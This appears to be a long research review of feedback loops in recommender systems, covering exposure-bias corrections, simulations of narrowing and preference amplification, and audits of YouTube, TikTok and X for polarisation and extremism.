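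Engineers often have to estimate the propensities too. If they estimate B's at 5% when it is really 10%, the weighted total is 300 instead of 150. This error of 150 is larger than the error of 135 from using the raw count of 15. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, prove a general version of this. Under some simplifying assumptions, weighting always reduces the bias if every estimated propensity lies between $\pi/(2-\pi)$ and 1, where $\pi$ is the true propensity. For a true propensity of 10%, that range is 5.3% to 100%, so overestimating is safer than underestimating.

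Gupta and colleagues studied software that suggests papers for researchers to cite. Researchers mostly come across papers in their own field, so a missing citation may mean only that the researcher never saw the paper. To test corrections for this, the team took the text of 41,600 real papers and made up the probabilities of exposure and citation, so that they knew the right answers. When a model ignored exposure, 67% of the citations it predicted were correct. A model that estimated exposure without any weighting reached 81%, and three weighted versions reached 82% to 83%, so most of the improvement came from modelling exposure rather than from weighting.

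Propensities also change as the loop runs. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DPR*, argue that corrections based on current click counts miss this, because an item's exposure today depends on its exposure in every earlier round. In their model, each round multiplies an item's exposure by its appeal and then rescales the total. If 50% of users like one item, 40% like another, and both start with equal exposure, the first item has more than nine times the exposure of the second after ten rounds.

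### Random exploration

A site can avoid estimating propensities by setting some of them itself. If it chooses between A and B with equal probability on a tenth of visits, B's propensity is exactly 50% on those visits and at least 5% overall. However, some people see worse recommendations as a result. Randomizing thoroughly is also hard with a large catalogue, because a single random slot divided among a million items gives each of them almost no exposure.

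Training on more randomised data can make a recommender less accurate. Xu and colleagues trained a model on Coat, a dataset that includes data from a randomised questionnaire. As they mixed in more of the randomised data, accuracy rose and then fell, while the recommended coats became steadily less popular. Their explanation is that popularity partly reflects real changes in fashion, which a recommender should follow.

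### Narrowing in a citation recommender

Gupta and colleagues also studied what happens when a citation recommender trains repeatedly on citations that it prompted. In their mathematical model, each field's share of the next round's recommendations is proportional to the citations it received in this round. Starting from an even split between two fields, the share of the more frequently cited field after $t$ rounds approaches

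$$1 - \frac{1}{1+c^t}$$

where $c$ is the ratio of the two fields' citation rates. Suppose a machine-learning researcher would cite 80% of the suitable papers she sees in either field, but has a 90% chance of noticing a machine-learning paper and a 60% chance of noticing a physics paper. The rates are 72% and 48%, so $c$ is 1.5. Machine learning's share rises from 50% to 60% after one round and 88% after five, although physics papers are just as relevant.

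Correcting for the chance of noticing a paper makes $c$ the ratio of the fields' relevance, which is 1 here, so the split stays even. But a small difference in relevance still compounds. If the researcher would cite 80% of the papers she sees in one field and 76% in the other, the first field's share reaches 74% after 20 rounds and 93% after 50. The corrected formula accounts for what researchers notice, but it still counts clicks without adjusting for how many recommendations each field received. Adjusting for both would hold the share at about 51%.

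A simulation used 410 real papers, sorted into two broad fields. The software recommended 20 papers for each one, simulated authors cited some of them, and the software retrained on the result. The share of recommendations from a paper's own field kept rising in both fields without a correction, but stayed stable with the weighted estimator. This is encouraging, but the simulation generated exposure the way the correction assumes. On a real site, exposure could depend on things the correction leaves out, such as an author's fame.

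### When users become more alike

The best-known simulation of retraining, by Chaney and colleagues, has 100 users with fixed tastes and adds ten new items each round. Each user chooses one item per round, based on its appeal and its place in the list. An item in tenth place has to be more than six times as appealing as the top one to be chosen. The simulation compares four ordinary recommenders with random lists and with an "ideal" system that is given the exact value each user would get from each item.

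In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and again after every later round. To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the overlap between the items they had chosen. They then subtracted the overlap the same pair would have under the ideal system, because some similarity is desirable: people with the same tastes should often choose the same things.

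When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap stayed above the ideal and kept growing, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. The users who did worst tended to be the ones whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Among users paired at random instead of with their neighbours, ranking by popularity made choices most alike and matching items by their attributes made them least alike.

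The comparison between single and repeated training doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. A recommender that trains once can suggest only items that existed at the time, and users never choose the same item twice, so it may have run out of appealing items to suggest, leaving users to pick from the new arrivals. The simulated users also knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so recommendations could give them little new information. Real people often use recommendations to find things they have never heard of, which this simulation largely leaves out.

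In a preliminary test, weighting the clicks made users less alike and increased the value they got. This suggests that exposure bias caused at least some of the excess similarity.

### When tastes change as well

In those simulations, a perfect correction could recover what people wanted, but this is no longer possible if recommendations change what people want. Jiang and colleagues, whose theorem describes interests that grow without limit, also simulated a user who was shown five of 100 possible items at each step. Clicking an item changed her interest in it by a fixed amount, and ignoring it had an equal and opposite effect.

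Every method except random choice soon narrowed its recommendations to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. Adding a little randomness to an accurate recommender sped up this narrowing, because random showings revealed the items that would grow on the user fastest, which weren't the ones she liked most at the start. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed it. Exploration can therefore reduce exposure bias while making tastes more extreme.

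To prevent runaway interest, new items had to arrive faster for some recommendation methods than for others. A pool that grew with the square root of time was enough for random choice, and nearly enough for an algorithm that tries every new item before repeating old ones. Thompson sampling, which explores less, required the pool to grow in proportion to time. A recommender that was given the user's exact interests and always showed their current favourites produced runaway interest at every rate tested.

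Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper from Facebook and Harvard, objected that this model treats items as unrelated, when collaborative filtering works by learning from similar items. In their model, the system uses vectors for users and items, and updates the user's vector after each response. The user's real chance of liking an item is

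$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{predicted}} + \text{drift}$$

The drift is positive if the system predicts a better-than-even chance that the user will like the item, and negative if it predicts a worse one. The only equilibrium is a prediction of exactly 50% for every item, and it is unstable. If the items vary enough in their features and the system starts with any other prediction about her, the magnitude of her vector grows at every update, though the proof doesn't establish how fast or how far. In simulations, items the system expected her to like became near-certain hits, and the rest became near-certain misses. Steeper rankings made recommendations concentrate faster on what she already liked.

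At the middle setting used in many of the simulations, an item with a predicted chance of 62% has a real chance of 79%. At the lowest setting, the real chance is 69%. These gaps suggest that the drift is more than "slight", as Facebook's summary of this work, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), describes it.

The more serious problem is that drift starts from the system's prediction instead of the user's own taste. If the system wrongly predicts a 62% chance that someone who hates boxing will like a boxing video, then in the model she likes it 79% of the time. Preferences grow because people in the model are always a little more extreme than the system predicts. The result applies to people who behave this way, and the paper doesn't measure how many do.

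Kalimeris and colleagues ran a live experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They identified users who had been shown more than 25% borderline nudity among their videos over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they cut the scores of such videos by 90%, while a similar group kept the usual rankings. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment shows that Facebook could reduce this exposure without losing engagement, and that the old ranking had not maximised engagement for these users. It is weak evidence that users' tastes change, because cutting the scores would also reduce exposure for someone whose tastes stayed the same.

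### Removing the loop from old data

If a log mixes users' tastes with the effects of recommendations, it might be possible to separate the two afterwards. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried this in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, using a single table of users' ratings with no record of when people rated items or what the system had shown them.

The method needs five assumptions:

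1. The recommender works by item-based filtering, and users' accepted recommendations become new ratings.
2. An average chance of acceptance can stand in for users' individual decisions.
3. The loop leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. A single number, $\alpha$, describes the strength of the loop, and each further pass multiplies its effect by $\alpha$ again.
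5. The effects shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

The method then breaks the ratings into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like action films. Each pattern has a strength, called a singular value. The assumptions imply that the loop changes a true strength $\sigma$ into

$$\sigma_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha\sigma^2}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, a weak pattern of 0.2 barely changes, to 0.21, while a strong one of 0.8 grows to 2.2. Solving the equation backwards gives an estimate of the original strengths. Sinha and colleagues then flagged ratings that differed too much from their estimated originals:

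| Data | Known feedback | Ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes) | None | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | None | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts visible | Popularity counts | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens, three datasets | Recommender | 28–38% |

The scores are in the right order, and some details are convincing. Netflix's television series, which usually have their own followings, scored lower than its films. For most of the series examined, the first season scored higher than the second, which makes sense because people rarely need a recommendation to continue a series.

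But the method flagged 11% of ratings in the MusicLab data even when listeners saw no download counts, so it can flag ordinary shared tastes as the effects of a loop. Beer and wine ratings also scored higher than food ratings, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that drinkers might be responding to common features such as a wine's age, which would not be a recommender effect. A single table of ratings can't show whether the recommender amplified a pattern or the pattern was always strong. Records of what the system showed each person would make it much easier to tell.

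### Two simulated years of shopping and music

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated retraining with real purchase and listening records. Their Amazon data covers 1,021 American shoppers and 1,448 items from 2018 to 2020. The items seem to be kinds of product, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The Last.fm data covers 366 listeners and 9,254 artists from 2006 to 2008.

The experiments covered eight algorithms. ItemKNN is item-based filtering, as in the three-person example. BPR and NeuMF learn vectors for users and items, while NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL use the network that links users to the items they chose. DeepFM and DCN-V2 also use information such as a user's age or an item's category.

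Each algorithm was trained and tested on the first six months of real data. The simulation then ran for 24 months, with each simulated person making as many choices per day as in the real records. The adoption rate, $\eta$, took five values: 0, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. When simulated people followed the recommender, they picked from a list of 20 items. The algorithms were retrained every month on the choices made so far, with a limit on older data in the second year.

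The main measure of diversity is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when choices are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a few. Barlacchi and colleagues calculated it for each person, over the items that person had chosen, and for the whole catalogue.

At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations often looked more diverse. With every algorithm on Last.fm, the individual Gini fell sharply as the adoption rate rose. On Amazon, the change was small, and with some algorithms diversity was slightly lower at intermediate adoption rates. But within each run, the individual Gini rose month after month, so diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain from recommendations is "illusory".

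This revises what the same researchers reported four months earlier. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded from Amazon data alone that the loop increases individual diversity, mainly among medium and heavy buyers.

### Why diversity fell without any recommendations

At an adoption rate of zero, nobody chooses from the recommender's list. The software still retrains every month, but its output can't affect anyone. Something else must cause the fall at zero, and it could also cause much of the fall at the other rates.

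One candidate is the rule for independent choices. Of the items that a simulated person considers, 40% are currently popular with everyone, 40% come from that person's own past choices and 20% are unfamiliar. The simulation refreshes this selection every month, so past choices and popularity affect later choices even without a recommender. The appeal of item $i$ to user $u$ is then

$$V_{u,i} = c_u + G_u\log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \text{noise}$$

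$c_u$ is the user's average activity, which is the same for every item and so doesn't affect the choice. $G_u$ is the user's own Gini coefficient, $s_i$ is the item's popularity, and $\lambda$ sets a bonus for rare items. The formula has no term for a user's lasting preference for one item over another. It also has a reinforcing loop of its own, because popular items appeal more to a user as that user's choices become less even.

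The Gini coefficient itself is another candidate. It seems to be calculated over a person's whole purchase history, and it tends to rise as that history grows, even if tastes stay the same. Suppose half of a shopper's purchases are coffee and the rest are spread equally over five other products. After two purchases, one of coffee and one of tea, her Gini is 0. After 100 purchases, 50 of coffee and ten of each other product, it is 0.33.

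The measure also ignores products that a person has never bought, so it captures how evenly she spreads her purchases but not how many different products she buys. Someone who has bought coffee and tea ten times each has a Gini of 0. If she then tries ten new products once each, her Gini rises to 0.5, which would count as a loss of diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the result as a narrowing of what people consume, but a rising Gini doesn't establish that.

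"Illusory" therefore seems too strong. Comparing people at the same date with different adoption rates is the right way to isolate the effect of relying on recommendations, because everything else is the same. An exercise class for 80-year-olds could help even if, after a two-year trial, both groups were weaker than when they started. In the simulation, choices became less even over time for everyone, but on Last.fm they ended up more even with recommendations than without them.

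People can spread their choices more evenly without choosing anything new. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, they mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already knew. Measuring each month separately, with the same number of choices per person, would remove the effect of growing histories. Running the simulation with a fixed choice rule would show how much of the remaining fall comes from updating the rule.

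### Concentration across the catalogue

The results for the whole catalogue depend heavily on the algorithm and the data. With SpectralCF on Amazon, the collective Gini at the end of the run was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. The Gini would take these values if 29% and 5% of the catalogue, respectively, shared all the sales equally and the rest sold nothing. At 80% adoption, coffee sold 36% more than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less.

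BPR and DCN-V2 also increased concentration sharply on Amazon. With all three algorithms, the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption. ItemKNN had a much weaker effect and directed some purchases towards niche items.

This difference was partly visible before the loop began. In the initial Amazon test, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7% of the catalogue, DCN-V2's 4% and BPR's 7%, while the other five algorithms' covered between 39% and 71%. An algorithm that recommends the same few items to everyone will concentrate sales even if it never retrains, so the final Gini doesn't measure how much retraining added. A run with the first model frozen for two years would provide the missing comparison.

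On Last.fm, concentration changed much less with the adoption rate, and the overlap between listeners rose by 15% at most. The most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it. Low coverage can't fully explain concentration, since most of the algorithms also covered less than 30% of the Last.fm catalogue. Listeners had far more items to choose from and much less in common at the start, which probably limited how far their choices could converge.

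Within each run, concentration grew more slowly as time went on, which fits a reinforcing loop that levels off.

### What simulations cannot show

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an effect, but not that real people meet those assumptions, and the results here depend heavily on what is assumed about people. Chaney and colleagues' users never change their tastes, Kalimeris and colleagues' always become more extreme than the system predicts, and Barlacchi and colleagues' have no lasting tastes when they choose for themselves. Boredom is one obvious way a real loop could correct itself, but most of the simulations leave it out. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, clicking lowers the user's interest in about half of the items, but most of the recommenders soon settle on items that the user likes more with each click.

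Simulations also can't reliably show how large these effects are or how quickly they develop. A "round" in most of these models has no fixed length in days, and a community of 100 users may behave very differently from one of 100 million. The simulated catalogues also don't respond to demand, whereas creators and sellers on real platforms make more of what the recommender promotes. Chaney and colleagues note that companies such as Netflix already use viewing data to decide what to produce. Producing more of what is promoted could make concentration much worse than in a simulation, or it could supply the steady stream of new items that Jiang and colleagues propose as a remedy.

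A platform could measure the effect of retraining directly by assigning large groups of similar users to separate copies of its recommender. One copy would retrain on all of its group's clicks, another would retrain with exposure weights, and a third would keep its original model. The groups' data would have to stay separate to avoid symbiosis bias. The frozen model would also become outdated, as Pinterest's did within two weeks, so comparing the two retrained copies would be more informative. If exposure bias is driving the loop, the range of items people see should shrink faster with ordinary retraining than with weighted retraining.

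## Whether the loop drives people's reading apart

A recommender can narrow what people read without dividing them. If every visitor to a news site ends up reading the same 20 stories, the range has shrunk, but the visitors' reading has become more alike. Consumption polarisation occurs when opposed groups read less and less of the same material. Not every difference in exposure counts as polarisation. For example, YouTube showed the 160 automated accounts different political issues depending on their hobbies, but roughly the same balance of left and right.

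Consumption polarisation is also easy to confuse with a general shift towards more extreme material. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, measure the two separately. They give each news story a stance $s$ from −2 (extreme left) through 0 (centre) to 2 (extreme right). Over a window of $n$ recent clicks, the two measures are

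$$\text{Extremism} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all clicks}} |s|$$

$$\text{Polarisation} = \overline{s}_{\text{right-leaning readers}} - \overline{s}_{\text{left-leaning readers}}$$

where $\overline{s}$ is the average stance of the stories that a group clicked. If left-leaning readers click only moderate-left stories and right-leaning readers only moderate-right ones, extremism is 1 and polarisation is 2. If both groups split their clicks evenly between the extreme left and the extreme right, extremism is at its maximum of 2 and polarisation is zero.

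### Twenty-four rankings that changed with their readers' clicks

D'Ignazi and colleagues built a small news site and a model of how people use it. The site lists ten stories about one event. Readers arrive one at a time, click a story, and then decide whether to like or share it. The chance that a reader with stance $s_u$ clicks story $n$, which is in position $r_n$, is

$$P(\text{click } n) \propto \beta^{-r_n}\, C(s_n, s_u)$$

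Here $\beta$ is the strength of position bias, and $C$ describes how readers of each stance divide their clicks among stories of each stance.

The site ranks stories for left-leaning, centre and right-leaning readers separately, using each story's popularity points in that group. A click adds one point to the story's total in the reader's own group, or $1+\eta$ if the reader also likes or shares it. It adds $1-\lambda$ times as much to the totals in the other two groups. When $\lambda$ is 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and when $\lambda$ is 1, each group's ranking depends only on its own members.

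The first experiment measured how people behave when the ranking does not respond to them. In May and June 2025, 432 Americans gave their positions on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they saw ten headlines in random order, labelled left, centre or right, and chose one. Moving a story up one place multiplied its clicks by about 1.09, so a story at the top would get roughly 2.2 times as many clicks as an equally appealing one in tenth place. Compared with picking at random, readers at either extreme clicked stories of their own stance about 1.5 times as often, and centre readers about twice as often. After clicking, about 50% of extreme-left readers and 47% of extreme-right readers said they would like or share the story, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

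In the second experiment, 1,534 participants closed the loop by using rankings that changed after every visit. Half of the rankings were shared by everyone and counted only clicks ($\lambda=0$, $\eta=0$). The other half used full personalisation and a large reward for likes and shares ($\lambda=1$, $\eta=100$). Each version had three separate rankings per topic, making 24 in all, and each ranking received about 253 visits.

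Under the personalised version, left- and right-leaning readers clicked extreme stories from their own side about 20% more often, and centrist stories lost 15% to 20% of their clicks. (These are presumably relative changes, because a position factor of 1.09 is too small to produce a rise of 20 percentage points.) The stories' average positions, where 1 is the top, show what changed:

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
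|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-leaning readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centre readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-leaning readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Extremism rose on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change. Polarisation rose on every topic except gender policies.

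### How extreme readers change what moderates see

Nobody in the second experiment saw the same topic twice, so each person's clicks affected only the pages that other people saw later.

In a hypothetical example, 50 moderate-right and 50 extreme-right readers visit a ranking that counts only right-leaning clicks. They choose between a moderate story and an extreme one, and 60% of each group picks the story that matches its own stance. Each story gets 50 clicks, so a site that counted only clicks would rank them equally.

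Suppose the site adds 100 points for a like or share. If 35% of moderates and 47% of extreme readers like or share what they click, a moderate's click is worth 36 points on average and an extreme reader's is worth 48. The extreme story gets 20 clicks from moderates and 30 from extreme readers, for a total of 2,160 points. The moderate story gets 2,040 points. The extreme story therefore ranks higher, although the two are equally popular.

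The next moderates to arrive see the extreme story first. With a position factor of 1.09, moving that story from just below the other one to just above it raises the share of moderates who choose it from about 38% to 42%, even if none of them changes their opinion. Their clicks earn the story more points, which help keep it on top.

Personalisation matters because it removes opposing clicks from each group's ranking. In the shared ranking, left-leaning readers' clicks count against right-wing stories, right-leaning readers' clicks count against left-wing ones, and centre readers' clicks strongly favour centrist ones. Under full personalisation, only moderates on the same side offset the clicks of extreme readers. Full personalisation also protects centre readers, because clicks from the left and right no longer affect their ranking, and their own clicks did not change significantly. The readers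 drawn towards extreme stories were already on the same side as those stories.

### How much the experiment establishes

The experiment changed both settings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The evidence on that comes from simulations based on the first experiment's measurements. Raising either setting in the simulations increased both extremism and polarisation, and personalisation alone produced more polarisation than rewarding likes and shares alone. The simulations also predicted the second experiment's results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88 for each measure across the eight combinations of topic and version.

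The "neutral" version favoured centrist stories. It put them near the top, at an average position of 2.4, while a random order would have put every kind of story at an average of 5.5. For right-leaning readers, extreme-right stories ranked 4.5 places higher in the other version, but about half of that rise only brought them to where a random order would have put them. So part of the increase in extreme clicks comes from removing a ranking that favoured the centre. The first experiment's random order could serve as a third comparison.

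Three rankings per topic and version is also few. The published significance tests treat clicks as independent observations, although each click affects the rankings later readers see. D'Ignazi and colleagues got the same pattern after grouping clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but blocks from one ranking still share its history. If the tests compared whole rankings, even a perfect separation between one version's three rankings and the other's three would give a one-sided p-value of only 0.05. A single test combining all four topics would be more informative.

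"Extreme" is a broad label here. The stances came from Ground News, a site that rates outlets, and the extreme-left category included outlets rated "left" as well as "far left". Participants often judged stories in the extreme categories to be moderate. Many people who called themselves moderate in general took an extreme position on a particular topic, so the extreme readers were not a small fringe.

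The setting was artificial too. Participants had to choose one of ten political headlines and could not choose a non-political story. A reward of 100 points for a like is large compared with the weights X has published, in which a like counts barely more than a click, though copying a post's link counts 50 times as much as a click. On the other hand, everyone in the experiment made exactly one click per topic. On a real site, people with strong views may also visit and click more often, which would strengthen the effect.

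### One reader and one recommender

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled the opposite case, in which one person's clicks shape that person's own later pages and nobody else is involved. The reader has an opinion $o_t$ between −1 and 1 on some issue. Each article has a position $p_t$, which is either 1 (in favour) or −1 (against). The model is

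$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\,o_0 + \beta\,o_t + \gamma\,p_t$$

$$P(\text{click}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + o_t\,p_t)$$

The reader's new opinion is a weighted average of her starting opinion, her current opinion and the latest headline. She is more likely to click on articles she agrees with, but every headline affects her opinion, whether or not she clicks. The recommender tracks how often she has clicked each kind of article. It shows the more successful kind with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other kind with probability $\varepsilon$.

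Most simulated readers ended up with more extreme opinions than they started with. Depending on which kind of article the recommender settles on, the average opinion approaches

$$\frac{\alpha\,o_0 \pm \gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

With one of the paper's settings ($\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.7$, $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$), a reader whose opinion starts mildly in favour, at 0.3, moves to 0.5 if the recommender settles on favourable articles. If her early clicks happen to make it settle on unfavourable ones, she moves to −0.1. If it picks articles at random, she ends up at 0.2.

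The effect on her reading is larger. The formulas imply that 98% of her clicks go to favourable articles in the first case and 96% to unfavourable articles in the second. With random recommendations, 60% would go to favourable articles. Two people with identical opinions could therefore end up reading almost entirely opposite sides because of luck in their first few clicks.

Little of this one-sidedness comes from the change in her opinion. If headlines had no influence on her ($\gamma=0$), her opinion would stay at 0.3, and she would click on 65% of the favourable articles she saw and 35% of the unfavourable ones. The recommender would normally settle on favourable articles and show them 95% of the time, and 97% of her clicks would be on them. The main cause is the recommender's rule of nearly always showing the more successful kind. If it instead showed the two kinds in proportion to their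 click rates, 78% of her clicks would be on favourable articles.

More randomness reduces the effect but also reduces clicks. In the favourable case, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the reader's final opinion from 0.5 to 0.4 and the share of articles she clicks from 72.5% to 62%. Rossi and colleagues show that some trade-off of this kind is built into the model. However, the model contains only one issue and two kinds of article, and recommendations are the only outside influence on the reader.

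### Following YouTube's recommendations

Researchers who audit a real platform have to choose what their accounts will click, but they don't have to assume how the recommender works. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, 100,000 sock puppets each watched about 100 political videos and then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps.

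The videos hardly became more extreme. Among videos from an account's own side, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mix of videos changed more for very right-wing accounts, which were getting 37% more very right-wing recommendations by the end of the trail than at the start. There was no comparable increase for very left-wing accounts.

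Recommendations of channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% to 2.5% over the first ten steps, then declined. About 36% of the accounts were recommended at least one such channel. That share depends heavily on how many recommendations an account sees, so it can be high even when such recommendations are rare. At a constant rate of 2%, an account that sees 20 recommendations has a 33% chance of seeing at least one for such a channel.

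These accounts always accepted the next suggestion, which real people don't. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's contribution from the viewer's using "counterfactual bots". They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 of whom had a far-right news diet, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. Of the other three, one took the top suggestion beside the current video, one took a random suggestion beside it, and one took a random video from the homepage.

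On average, the rule-following accounts watched less partisan videos than the accounts that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and it stayed roughly constant over the 60 videos. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, its recommendations have had, if anything, a moderating influence.

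This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube carries passive viewers towards ever more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence that the recommender reduces partisan viewing, because the comparison is with what people watched when YouTube was already making recommendations to them. Suppose 20% of the videos a man watched would be partisan if YouTube had no recommender. With the recommender, 30% of the videos on his page are partisan, and he favours those, so they make up 40% of what he watches. An account that picks from his page at random watches 30%. By the counterfactual-bot method, the recommender lowers his partisan share by ten percentage points, even though that share is double what it would be without a recommender.

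A simulation makes it easy to add the missing comparison between what people choose with and without a recommender. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) simulated 600 users with fixed political tastes and a catalogue of 600 items, from far left to far right. The recommender used user-based collaborative filtering. For the baseline, they calculated what each user would choose from the whole catalogue without it.

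When users picked recommendations at random, as a simple bot might, the recommender showed them more and more far-left and far-right items wherever they started. For users who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they never consumed more extreme content than they did without a recommender, and on average they consumed less. The same recommender can therefore seem to promote extreme content in a bot audit and to reduce it in real viewing records.

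The politically extreme items in this simulation differ from the others only in having smaller, more concentrated audiences, so harmless niche subjects could show the same pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the simulation to an existence proof because they tried only one set of parameter values. The simulation also assumes that tastes never change, which excludes the process that Rossi and colleagues modelled.

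### Feeds that are far apart from the start

Comparisons over 20 or 60 videos measure change and can miss a difference already present on the first page. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) looked at that page in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*. During the 2022 French presidential campaign, they ran over 12,000 sessions in which an automated browser with no history opened YouTube's news section, chose a video at random and let autoplay pick four more.

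Nearly all the recommended videos by politicians with a clear party position were from the far left or far right. The sample sizes in the paper's regressions imply about 88,000 far-left recommendations, 15,000 far-right ones and 1,000 from the moderate left, centre and moderate right together. The paper's text gives much higher counts for the two extremes, but these add up to more than the total for the wider category they belong to. The two extremes already dominated at the first step, and their dominance increased only slightly afterwards.

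Watching a far-left video still multiplied the odds of another far-left recommendation by about seven. Sessions that started on different sides therefore tended to stay apart, even though the overall share of extreme videos hardly grew. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' terms, this is polarisation without rising extremism. Only five moderate-left and two centrist channels were among the thousand most recommended sources, but Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether YouTube favoured the extremes or had more popular videos from them.

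TikTok can also separate accounts' feeds quickly. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) followed 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days. Each account watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its assigned interests and skipped the rest. For accounts trained only on one side of American politics, political videos soon made up 60% to 80% of the feed, and most came from that side. The balance between the sides then stayed roughly constant. The feeds had little room to become more one-sided, and accounts that never watched videos from the other side gave TikTok no signal to show more of them.

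The result depended heavily on what else the accounts liked. When Pecher and colleagues trained accounts on cooking videos as well as politics, cooking took over the feed and politics nearly disappeared. Climate change nearly disappeared even for accounts trained on nothing else. Eight of them received six climate videos between them in 15 days, while the eight political accounts received 5,117 political ones. Politics could not disappear in this way in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment, because the list contained only political headlines.

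Audits also disagree about which side benefits. Ibrahim and colleagues found that TikTok favoured Republicans in 2024. Attacks on Democrats made up 14.2% of partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on both sides, and about 85% of the political videos shown to them leaned left, rising to 90%. One possible explanation is that criticism of the party in the White House does well on TikTok, since a Democrat was president during the earlier audit and a Republican during the later one. Two audits with different methods can't establish this, especially when one used only four accounts.

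Two audits of YouTube disagree about which way its recommendations lean. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots to reach the conclusion in its title. In the audit with 100,000 sock puppets, accounts trained on equal amounts of very left-wing and very right-wing videos got homepages that leaned right. The disagreement may again come from the difference between the mix of videos on a page and how quickly that mix changes.

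### Other people's clicks in an audit

Most of these audits vary an account's own history but not other people's clicks. But in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment, the difference came entirely from how the site counted other people's clicks. An audit could therefore find no drift in any single account even if the site's way of counting clicks had been changing everyone's pages for years, because each new account's first page would already reflect those changes.

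Ibrahim and colleagues' data offer weak evidence of such a change. They replaced their TikTok accounts every week from April to November 2024 and trained the new ones on videos from the same creators. Each week, the share of political videos jumped after training and then declined. But over the campaign, TikTok showed Democratic and Republican accounts increasingly partisan feeds. An account's own history can't explain this increase, because every account was only a few days old. Real users may have clicked more partisan videos as the election approached, which would be a loop through other people's behaviour. Creators may also have posted more of them, or TikTok may have changed its software.

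## Whether the loop changes political attitudes, and whether the change reverses

The personalised rankings in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment drew readers towards extreme stories, but people can read very different things without changing their opinions, so clicks alone can't show whether attitudes changed. To measure attitude change, researchers have to alter people's feeds and then survey them.

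Some of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from mixing up the different kinds of change that surveys measure. *Attitude polarisation* means that opposed groups move further apart in their opinions on issues such as immigration, so a shift by everyone in the same direction doesn't count. *Affective polarisation* is growing dislike between political camps. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

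### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological one showed posts by accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic one reordered those posts, hid some and added posts by strangers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 6,043 of them completed a first survey in July. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

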